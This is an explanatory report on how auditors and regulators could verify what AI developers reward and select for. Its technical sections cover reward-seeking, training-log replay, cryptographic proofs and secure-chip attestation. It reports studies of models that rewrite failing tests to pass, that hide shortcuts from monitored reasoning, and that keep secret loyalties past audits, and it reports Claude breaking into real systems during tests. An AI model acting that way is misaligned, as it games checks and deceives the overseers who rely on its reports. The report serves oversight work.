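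An auditor could also compare a model's internal activity with that of other models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used this method to isolate three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. The promotion stopped when the researchers suppressed the features they had found. However, they had chosen prompts on which they knew the objectives would appear.

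Results on implanted behaviors may not carry over to commercial models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four white-box techniques and found that their performance varied greatly with how researchers had trained the test model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the same technique could help auditors discover a bias about race but make it harder to discover one about age. Black-box audits worked best on models that readily stated their bias. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such audits missed a model's loyalty unless the auditor knew which party it favored. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviors also help with naturally occurring ones.

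### Do models pursue their reward?

Even if an auditor overcame these difficulties and identified the learned objective exactly, that might not reveal what the developer had rewarded, because a model can learn a different objective from the one rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An auditor who correctly identified that objective would be wrong to conclude that the developer had rewarded running to the right.

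How often this happens is part of a longer dispute. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses "optimization target" to mean the objective a trained model has learned to pursue, not the developer's target. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting a reward without completing its task over completing the task without a reward. For example, a reward optimizer that is rewarded for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward.

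Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not automatically create an agent that seeks reward. Rewards change a model during training by strengthening whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. A homework helper rewarded for clear explanations might learn to write in short steps without representing the reward or trying to increase it. Turner later limited the argument to a family of methods that includes PPO, a common algorithm for training chatbots.

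Critics think reward-seeking is more likely than this. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that pursue reward. Even a simple training method might lead a model to develop an internal procedure for finding out what earns reward and doing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking, but describes some related motivations as at least as plausible.

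In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that language models' habit of exploiting flaws in their rewards does not show that the critics are right. A model that rewrites a failing test so that its code passes might be trying to get a high score, or it might have learned to rewrite tests because training reinforced that behavior. Both explanations predict the same behavior in ordinary coding tasks. To distinguish them, an auditor would need a situation in which the model knew that rewriting the test no longer earned a reward.

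The Claude model in the four-team exercise is evidence that a language model can pursue high scores in general, because it exploited errors that it had only read about. But its trainers intended to produce that objective, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces it. Højmark and colleagues have proposed a way to measure reward-seeking in other models.

Whichever side is right, the exercise also illustrates a problem for auditors. The trainers had reinforced only 47 of the model's 52 odd behaviors, so an auditor who found all 52 and assumed that the developer had rewarded each one would have been wrong about five. Even an auditor who correctly concluded that the model pursued high scores would not know from this what the developer's real reward model measured or how much weight it carried. If Turner is right about most models, the auditor faces the coin problem,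 in which the learned objective differs from the reward.

### Selection without a separate trace

The selection metric is even harder to recover. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the metric that shapes an agent during training from the states the agent acts to bring about, and argues that only those states guide its actions once training stops. The developer applies a selection metric to finished candidates, so it may not have shaped the model even during training.

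Suppose that a homework helper flatters students in 10% of its replies before reinforcement learning. One company trains eight versions without any reward for flattery. By chance, they flatter students in between 8% and 18% of replies, and the company releases the one at 18% because it brings the most students back. A second company includes a small bonus for flattery, gets a helper that flatters in 18% of replies, and releases it without looking at return visits. With β at 0.05, an auditor who applied the formula from IR³ would infer a bonus of about 0.034 points for flattery in both cases. Only the second company had one, and only the first selected for return visits. (These numbers are invented.)

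The difference would matter at the next release, when the second company could probably reduce the flattery by removing its bonus. The first company has no bonus to remove, and its next choice among candidates might favor some other habit that brings students back.

An auditor who had saved several years of releases might find that each version was a little better than the last at bringing students back, but no better at teaching them. The auditor could then reasonably suspect that the developer was selecting versions for return visits. But rewarding return visits during training could produce the same trend, and so could a change in the students who use the helper.

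Sometimes the model's parameters contain no trace of selection. Slingshot AI changed only the system prompt of its Ash chatbot, so an auditor who compared the underlying model before and after would have found identical parameters. The auditor could have read the winning instructions but could not have learned from them that the company chose them for user retention.

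## Can an auditor confirm that the records match the real training?

Slingshot AI's internal records could show that it chose Ash's instructions to increase user retention, but only if the records describe what the company did. Researchers have shown that, for small models, an auditor can check a training log by repeating part of the training. Cryptography or secure chips could make cheating harder. These methods apply to the training objective, but to check the selection metric, an auditor still depends mostly on documents and people.

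### How an honest record can be wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one way to catch a model cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning reward without doing the task properly.

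*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run, which applied a penalty to the model's reasoning, was small and didn't contribute to any released model. By the end of it, words related to cheating appeared 61% less often, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had also risen, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26% too, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

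Suppose a design document for such a run said the penalty applied only to solutions, and its author believed this. An auditor who trusted the document would not know that training had rewarded the model for keeping quiet, and might even take the 61% fall as a good sign.

Anthropic has disclosed similar mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from August 2026, including exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure and training directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. A company can also be wrong about its safeguards for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters for eleven months, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

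Preparing for an outside review can expose such errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered that set while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

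### Retraining part of a run

Technical checks usually begin with a commitment, in which the developer computes a hash of each file and gives the hashes to the auditor. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. For an audit of the objective, the files would include the training code, reward models, reward weights, training data in order of use, and the checkpoints saved during training. When the auditor later receives the files, matching hashes show that nobody has changed them since the developer computed the hashes, but not that the files were accurate to begin with.

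To test that, the auditor picks two neighboring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁, and repeats the training between them. If the auditor's result is W′, the log passes when

‖W′ − Wᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures the distance between the two sets of parameters. The tolerance ε is needed because different chips round numbers differently, so repeating the training honestly may not give exactly the same model.

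Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own training examples. The auditor could start from the logged replies and recompute their rewards. Suppose that the homework company commits to weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for predicted thumbs-up, and that a reply scored 1, 1.2 and 0.6 on these. Its reward should be 0.5 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.98. If the log shows 1.08, something the company didn't disclose added 0.10 points. (These numbers are invented.)

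In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed checking a training run by repeating segments of it, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge a convincing log. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud adapted the idea to prove which data a developer had used. They had the developer commit to the random seed in advance, so that it couldn't pick a convenient one later. Because a model does temporarily better on text it has just seen, their method also exposes data that the developer listed but never used.

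In tests on language models with up to about a billion parameters, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, their methods caught all the forgeries known at the time. But they could miss a small amount of undisclosed data, which is a serious gap because a small dataset can matter a great deal, as the conversations about ethical advice did in Anthropic's experiments.

An auditor who repeats only a sample of segments may also miss a brief departure from the log. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 10. An auditor who repeats 50 segments at random has about a 40% chance of including a falsified one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 260, or roughly a quarter of the run. If the developer had falsified 100 segments, repeating 50 would give a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a reward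 that the developer used throughout training than one used briefly.

The cost grows with the share of the run that the auditor repeats. Storing checkpoints adds to it. Each checkpoint that includes everything needed to resume training can take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

To repeat a segment, the auditor has to see the data and the code. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets a developer prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The developer commits to the data, the training procedure and the starting parameters, then produces a proof that these lead to the final model. A developer that departed from the procedure would have practically no chance of producing a proof that the auditor's software accepted.

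In principle, a company could use such a proof to show that its reward put zero weight on longer conversations while keeping every other weight secret, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a system called Kaizen in 2024 and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. An auditor could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove.

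Other designs are much faster. One called zkDL, from 2023, took less than a second per step for a network of similar size. In 2025, zkLoRA applied these proofs to fine-tuning Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, so it was much easier to prove than the full training of a 13-billion-parameter model.

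With secure hardware, the auditor trusts a chipmaker instead of relying on a mathematical proof. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a program's hash when the program loads, then uses a secret key stored on the chip to sign a statement of which code it is running. The auditor approves a training program in advance and later checks that the signed hash matches.

Protection slows a model already in use only slightly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2024 on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that protection usually slowed replies by less than 7%. Training slows more because many chips constantly exchange data, which they have to encrypt. When Jonghyun Lee and colleagues trained models on four protected H100s in 2025, each training step took eight times as long on average and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says that its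 newer Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic with almost no loss of speed.

But the developer usually controls the machines, and secure chips are weaker against someone who can open the server. TEE.fail, a paper from October 2025, describes an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with those keys could forge attestations about what was running, including on NVIDIA chips. An auditor who relied on attestation would also have to inspect the data center or seal the machines.

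| Method | Committed in advance | What the auditor checks | Overhead | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments | Data order, code, seed and checkpoints | Repeated training reaches the next checkpoint | The share of the run repeated, plus storage | Language models with up to about 1 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Data, procedure and starting parameters | A short proof that these lead to the final model | Less than a second to 15 minutes per step at 10 million parameters | Full training at 10 million parameters, partial fine-tuning at 13 billion |
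| Secure hardware | Hash of the approved program | A signed statement that the chip ran it | About 8 times slower in training on four H100s | Training on four chips; running a 70-billion-parameter model |

### What a flawless proof would leave open

None of these methods would, by itself, have caught Google's mistake, because they protect against a developer that lies about its training, not one that misunderstands it. If the code that Google committed to had contained the misapplied penalty, the repeated segment would have matched, the proof would have been valid, and the chip's attestation that it ran the code would have been accurate. An auditor would have done better to read a few hundred of the texts that the grader received and notice that they included the model's reasoning.

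A proof that a company used a particular reward model also doesn't show what that model rewards, so the auditor still needs probes like the one for flattery.

A proof of training also leaves out why the developer chose a particular version to release, which is a larger omission. The homework company could prove every step of all eight training runs, and the auditor would still not know why it released the version that brought the most students back, or whether the product manager's bonus depended on return visits.

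Commitments could help a little here too. Suppose the company commits in advance to a release rule: among the versions with at least 99% acceptable replies, it will release the one with which the most students finish their assignments. It also commits to the A/B results for every finalist before anyone makes a decision. In the earlier example with five versions, the company should release B under this rule, so if it releases D, the auditor knows it broke the rule and can ask why. Slingshot AI's procedure was close to this. But a company could follow its rule exactly and still influence the result by deciding which candidates to build, or by dropping some before the A/B test.

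An auditor also needs a claim that is precise enough to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about loss of human control, but OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent has the same weakness. OpenAI could make the promise more precise by stating that no reward signal favors longer sessions and that no launch review counts extra time as a benefit. A proof of training could address the first claim. To check the second, an auditor would have to find out what people said and wrote at the reviews.

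### Interviews, messages and whistleblowers

Much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI chose HH came from employees who spoke to the Times. With the company's permission, an auditor could collect similar evidence by reading launch messages and separately asking engineers, product managers and testers what decided a release. If their answers conflict with one another or with the messages, the auditor knows what to investigate further.

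METR's work shows that questioning a company can be useful even without access to its systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

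A written answer is only the company's word, but it has some value because it contains a specific claim, someone has to find out whether that claim is true, and a false answer could embarrass the company later. Asking for one is more likely to expose confusion than a deliberate lie.

Whistleblowers can reveal records that a company might not hand over to an auditor. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post used them to report that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content, and Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. An auditor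 checking what a company optimizes for would look for this kind of weight, but the public learned of it about four years after Facebook introduced it.

But leaks are unpredictable, and the leaker chooses what to include. Internal messages also become less informative if employees expect auditors to read them. A manager who wants to release the stickier version can argue for it in a meeting and write down only that it had "better overall quality".

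### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Two rounds of review in late 2026 show how much access matters. Both concerned catastrophic risk rather than Anthropic's optimization target, but they relied on similar private material.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment in its models as low. One of its supporting claims was that training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown and pervasive misalignment in the models. Even with all of its own records, the company was not very confident about what its training had produced.

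In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

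Private material therefore made the reviewers' view of a safeguard less favorable to the company. Jurkovic and colleagues could test Anthropic's reasoning and compare the public report with the fuller private version, but they could not check whether a training log was accurate because they had no log.

METR had much more access for two documents that it published on November 5. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive non-public data to judge whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The additional evidence allowed METR to question a specific judgment as well as the general argument.

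Readers, however, had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

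*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions. METR's conclusions are fragile by that definition, although Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim may still be true. A second auditor with the same access could make METR's conclusions less fragile by reproducing its checks.

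### Audits that go out of date

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If Slingshot AI had run its 48-hour comparisons of Ash back to back, it could have completed 45 during a three-month audit. An auditor who had shown that the first version won on symptom improvement would not know whether the forty-fifth did too.

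*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire when those assumptions no longer hold. It also proposes combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. For an audit of the objective, software could check daily that the hash of the reward weights matches the audited one and alert the auditor if it doesn't. Bonus schemes and release rules change less often, so an annual review might be enough. The choice among candidates is harder to cover because people make it, sometimes every week. The auditor could require a short record of each launch and investigate a few without warning.

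### Cost, secrecy and independence

An audit that includes samples of training logs and interviews would cost $1 million or more, by the estimate given earlier. Repeating part of a large training run could cost more. For a hypothetical run that used $100 million of computing, repeating 5% would cost $5 million. Auditors could reduce the cost by concentrating on reinforcement learning, the stage that uses reward signals, and skipping most of pretraining.

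Expert time is another constraint. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, and Anthropic had Claude review them instead. An outside auditor would also have to rely on AI at this scale and would need some reason to trust it, especially if the company being audited had built it.

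Secrecy limits what an auditor can publish more than what an auditor can learn. Anthropic gave METR the sensitive evidence, then removed it from the public version because it could help other developers. Developers would probably handle reward weights the same way. But an auditor can publish a useful finding about the target without revealing how the developer trained the model. For example, a statement that no reward signal favored longer sessions would give users the information they wanted while revealing little to competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers, and suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

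Outsiders are getting better access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Six people from METR began work on roughly these terms in October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. It could still redact confidential information from the assessment METR published in November.

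*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

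METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticize it. In its October review, METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. That doesn't answer the point about authority, though. A company that cooperates while the findings are tolerable might stop when they threaten a product launch, and an auditor that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

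*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. It also recommends standard contracts, so a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. None of these would stop a company from ending a voluntary arrangement. To prevent that, the auditor would need a right of access that the company can't revoke, either under a binding contract or by law.

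## What can regulators already demand, and what have they obtained?

Some governments already have access rights that companies can't withdraw. The European Union (EU) requires developers to write down what a general-purpose model is designed to optimize for, and China forbids companion services from making dependence a goal. California and New York instead restrict what chatbots may do with children. But most of what regulators and courts have made public about companies' targets comes from social media cases.

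### A duty to write the objective down

Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document how they trained the model, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If the homework company had trained such a model, complete documentation would list its three reward signals and their weights.

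That answer could still omit the selection metric. The annex covers the model and its training process, but the company used return visits only to choose between finished versions. A regulator might argue that selecting a version this way was a key design choice, but the text is unclear on this.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes a form based on the annex. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then trained on human preferences to make it more useful. That description would have fitted GPT-4o both before and after the update that made it flatter users. A provider could follow the sample closely and reveal almost nothing about how much weight it gave to users' approval in training.

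Few people can read this documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the office to request it for them. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate document about its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The public gets a summary of the training content. A school choosing a chatbot would therefore not see what the developer had told the AI Office about its objective, and might never learn whether the office had asked.

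Many companies that shape a chatbot's behavior don't have to answer at all. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In a hypothetical case where the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would be 300 times too small to count. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation, so Slingshot AI's eight rounds of selection for retention would not have triggered the duty either. The European Commission also exempts some free and open-source models, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

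The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, 18 months before that deadline.

Annex IV of the same law fits finished products better. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to document what the system is designed to optimize for. For the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an honest provider would have written "total medical spending", which might have alerted a careful reader to the problem before anyone measured it. But in 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

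Voluntary disclosure doesn't supply the missing information. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. One indicator in the 2023 version covered the learning objective of each training stage, but a developer could satisfy it by describing how the stage changed the model instead. It did not require reward weights or a selection metric. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the comparison is rough because the researchers changed the indicators in between.

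### China's ban on dependence as a goal

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that simulate a person and offer "sustained emotional interaction", as translated in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Customer service, office assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction, so the rules probably wouldn't cover our homework helper.

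Article 10 regulates the developer's aim. It bars providers from adopting "service goals" (服務目標) of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has the same wording.

An English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), says instead that providers must not "design services" to do these things. The difference matters because an inspector can judge a design by looking at the product, while a ban on a goal could also cover a company that chose versions of its product to make users dependent, even if no single reply looked manipulative.

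Proving such a breach would be hard. Few companies write down that they want users to become dependent. A company that selects for daily return visits can say, as OpenAI does, that people return because the product is useful. The rules don't define a service goal or specify whether return visits or time spent would count as evidence of one.

The required safety assessments would not help regulators much in finding out what a developer optimizes for. Providers must send one to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. City-Yuwa lists the required topics, which include training data, crisis handling, complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Reward signals and the measure used to choose between versions aren't on the list. The regulator reviews the assessments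 every year, mainly on paper, and can inspect a company that has failed to carry one out properly.

Two other sets of Chinese rules come closer. Since 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms have had to publish the algorithms' basic principles and purpose, although a published purpose is only a stated target. They also may not build models that induce addiction. The companion-AI rules require providers to register their algorithms under the same system. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, also describe ethics reviews that consider whether a developer has reasonably disclosed an algorithm's purpose and logic. They expect companion AI to need a further review by outside experts unless another approval process already covers ethics.

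China also regulates features. A companion chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. An inspector could check the first rule by saying goodbye to the chatbot, as De Freitas and colleagues did with six companion apps. That rule is therefore easier to enforce than the ban on a goal, but a company could comply with it and still select for dependence in other ways.

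The rules had an effect before they came into force. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from their chatbots. Xinhua reports that a third major service, Yuanbao, also announced a suspension of its agents. These withdrawals show that the rules can change products quickly, but they don't show what the companies had been optimizing for.

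Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the rules to move companies away from maximizing engagement. The fines alone are unlikely to do that, since the largest is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins) and applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is a much stronger threat.

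### California and New York regulate behavior

In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong counted 11 US states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. California and New York have since added stricter ones. The table shows how close the main laws in California, New York and China come to addressing what a developer optimizes for.

| Law | Closest provision to the aim | Who sees the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
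|---|---|---|---|
| China's companion rules | Dependence may not be a service goal | Provincial regulators | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| California SB 243 | None | The public sees the self-harm protocol; a state office will receive annual reports | In force; reports begin in July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | A chatbot may not suggest that a child needs to return often | An auditor sees records; the attorney general and public get summaries | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 |
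| New York S9051B | Outputs may not put engagement ahead of safety guardrails | The attorney general can investigate | Signed; the text sets a start date of January 1, 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report how often they referred users to crisis services. The word "objectives" appears only in the definition of AI, and a company could openly optimize its chatbot for the time users spend on it and still comply.

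SB 1119, which California's governor signed on September 10, 2026, goes much further. GovBuddy, a legislation tracker, gives the final text in *SB 1119* (2026). By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the company must turn off push notifications. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. These limits would reduce some of the gains from selecting for engagement, but the law doesn't forbid doing so. A chatbot that brought children back every day without asking them to return would not break the law through its return rate alone.

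Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must also assess the risk of harm to children. The law covers severe psychological harm, physical and financial harm, discrimination and serious intrusions on privacy. A child who fails to learn algebra because a chatbot does all the homework has probably suffered none of these, so even a thorough assessment could miss the homework helper's main fault.

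The audits are more promising. By January 2029, and every two years thereafter, an independent auditor must check whether the company has followed the law. The company must give the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary". An auditor checking the rule on flattery could reasonably argue that this includes tests of the reward model, since a model that rewards flattery will tend to undo other safeguards. But the law doesn't mention reward signals or A/B results, and a company might argue that the finished chatbot's behavior is enough. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

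The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause, although the company may redact trade secrets. The company only has to publish a high-level summary. (GovBuddy also describes an annual public report by the attorney general, but the signed text doesn't require one.) Parents could therefore learn that a chatbot passed its audit, but not which records the auditor read.

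The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including flattery, emotional appeals and claims of a personal relationship. The list also includes outputs that "optimize user engagement" and override the chatbot's safety guardrails. This item restricts outputs rather than the optimization target, and only when they conflict with the guardrails. In the earlier formula, a company may not release a version below the threshold c to raise engagement, but it may still release the most engaging version above c.

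*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on October 28, 2026, and calls the compliance deadline unsettled. The law's definition is broad enough to include general-purpose assistants as well as companions, and companies must treat a user as a minor until they have checked the user's age. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. There is no routine audit, so the state would probably learn what a company optimizes for only through an investigation or a lawsuit.

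### Europe's powers over large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators stronger inspection powers than any of the chatbot laws above. The strongest of these powers apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it too.

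| DSA provision | What it requires or permits | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system and why some matter more than others | Anyone who reads the terms of service |
| Article 37 | An independent auditor checks compliance every year, with access to data and premises | Regulators; the public sees a redacted report |
| Article 40 | A platform must explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, and share some data with approved researchers | Regulators; researchers see the data |
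| Article 69 | The Commission may inspect premises and records and demand explanations of algorithms | The Commission |
| Article 72 | The Commission may order access to databases and algorithms and require a company to keep documents | The Commission and experts it appoints |

Article 27 covers nearly all online platforms, not just the largest. A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement should say so, but the article doesn't require it to publish numerical weights or name the metric it uses to choose which ranking to launch. Regulators could use Article 40 to obtain that metric, because it lets them ask how a platform tests its algorithms, and the explanation should include how the platform judges the results.

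In January 2025, the Commission used these powers to ask X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered the company to preserve documents about further changes until the end of the year. An auditor would need similar documents to find out why a developer had replaced one version of a chatbot with another. But X's documents went to the Commission, so users did not learn from them what the company was optimizing for.

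In February 2026, after examining TikTok's risk assessments and internal data and documents, the Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design violated the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender, and argued that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app. A company that selects for return visits would count frequent opening as a success.

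That view was not a final ruling, and TikTok had the right to respond. The Commission complained that TikTok had not properly assessed and reduced the risks of its design. The DSA doesn't forbid optimizing for time spent, so the Commission could win the case without proving what TikTok optimized for. However, the Commission's proposed remedies included changes to the recommender, as well as breaks and limits on scrolling.

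An earlier case ended faster. In 2024, TikTok Lite, a version of the app, gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards program from the EU. The Commission did not need to search internal records to find this incentive because every user could see it, but a reward signal used to train a chatbot is much harder to see.

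### Orders and lawsuits in the United States

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. An honest answer about revenue could show that a company has a reason to optimize for engagement, but not whether it does so.

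The FTC made these demands under its power to conduct studies, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency can keep companies' answers confidential and publish only general findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

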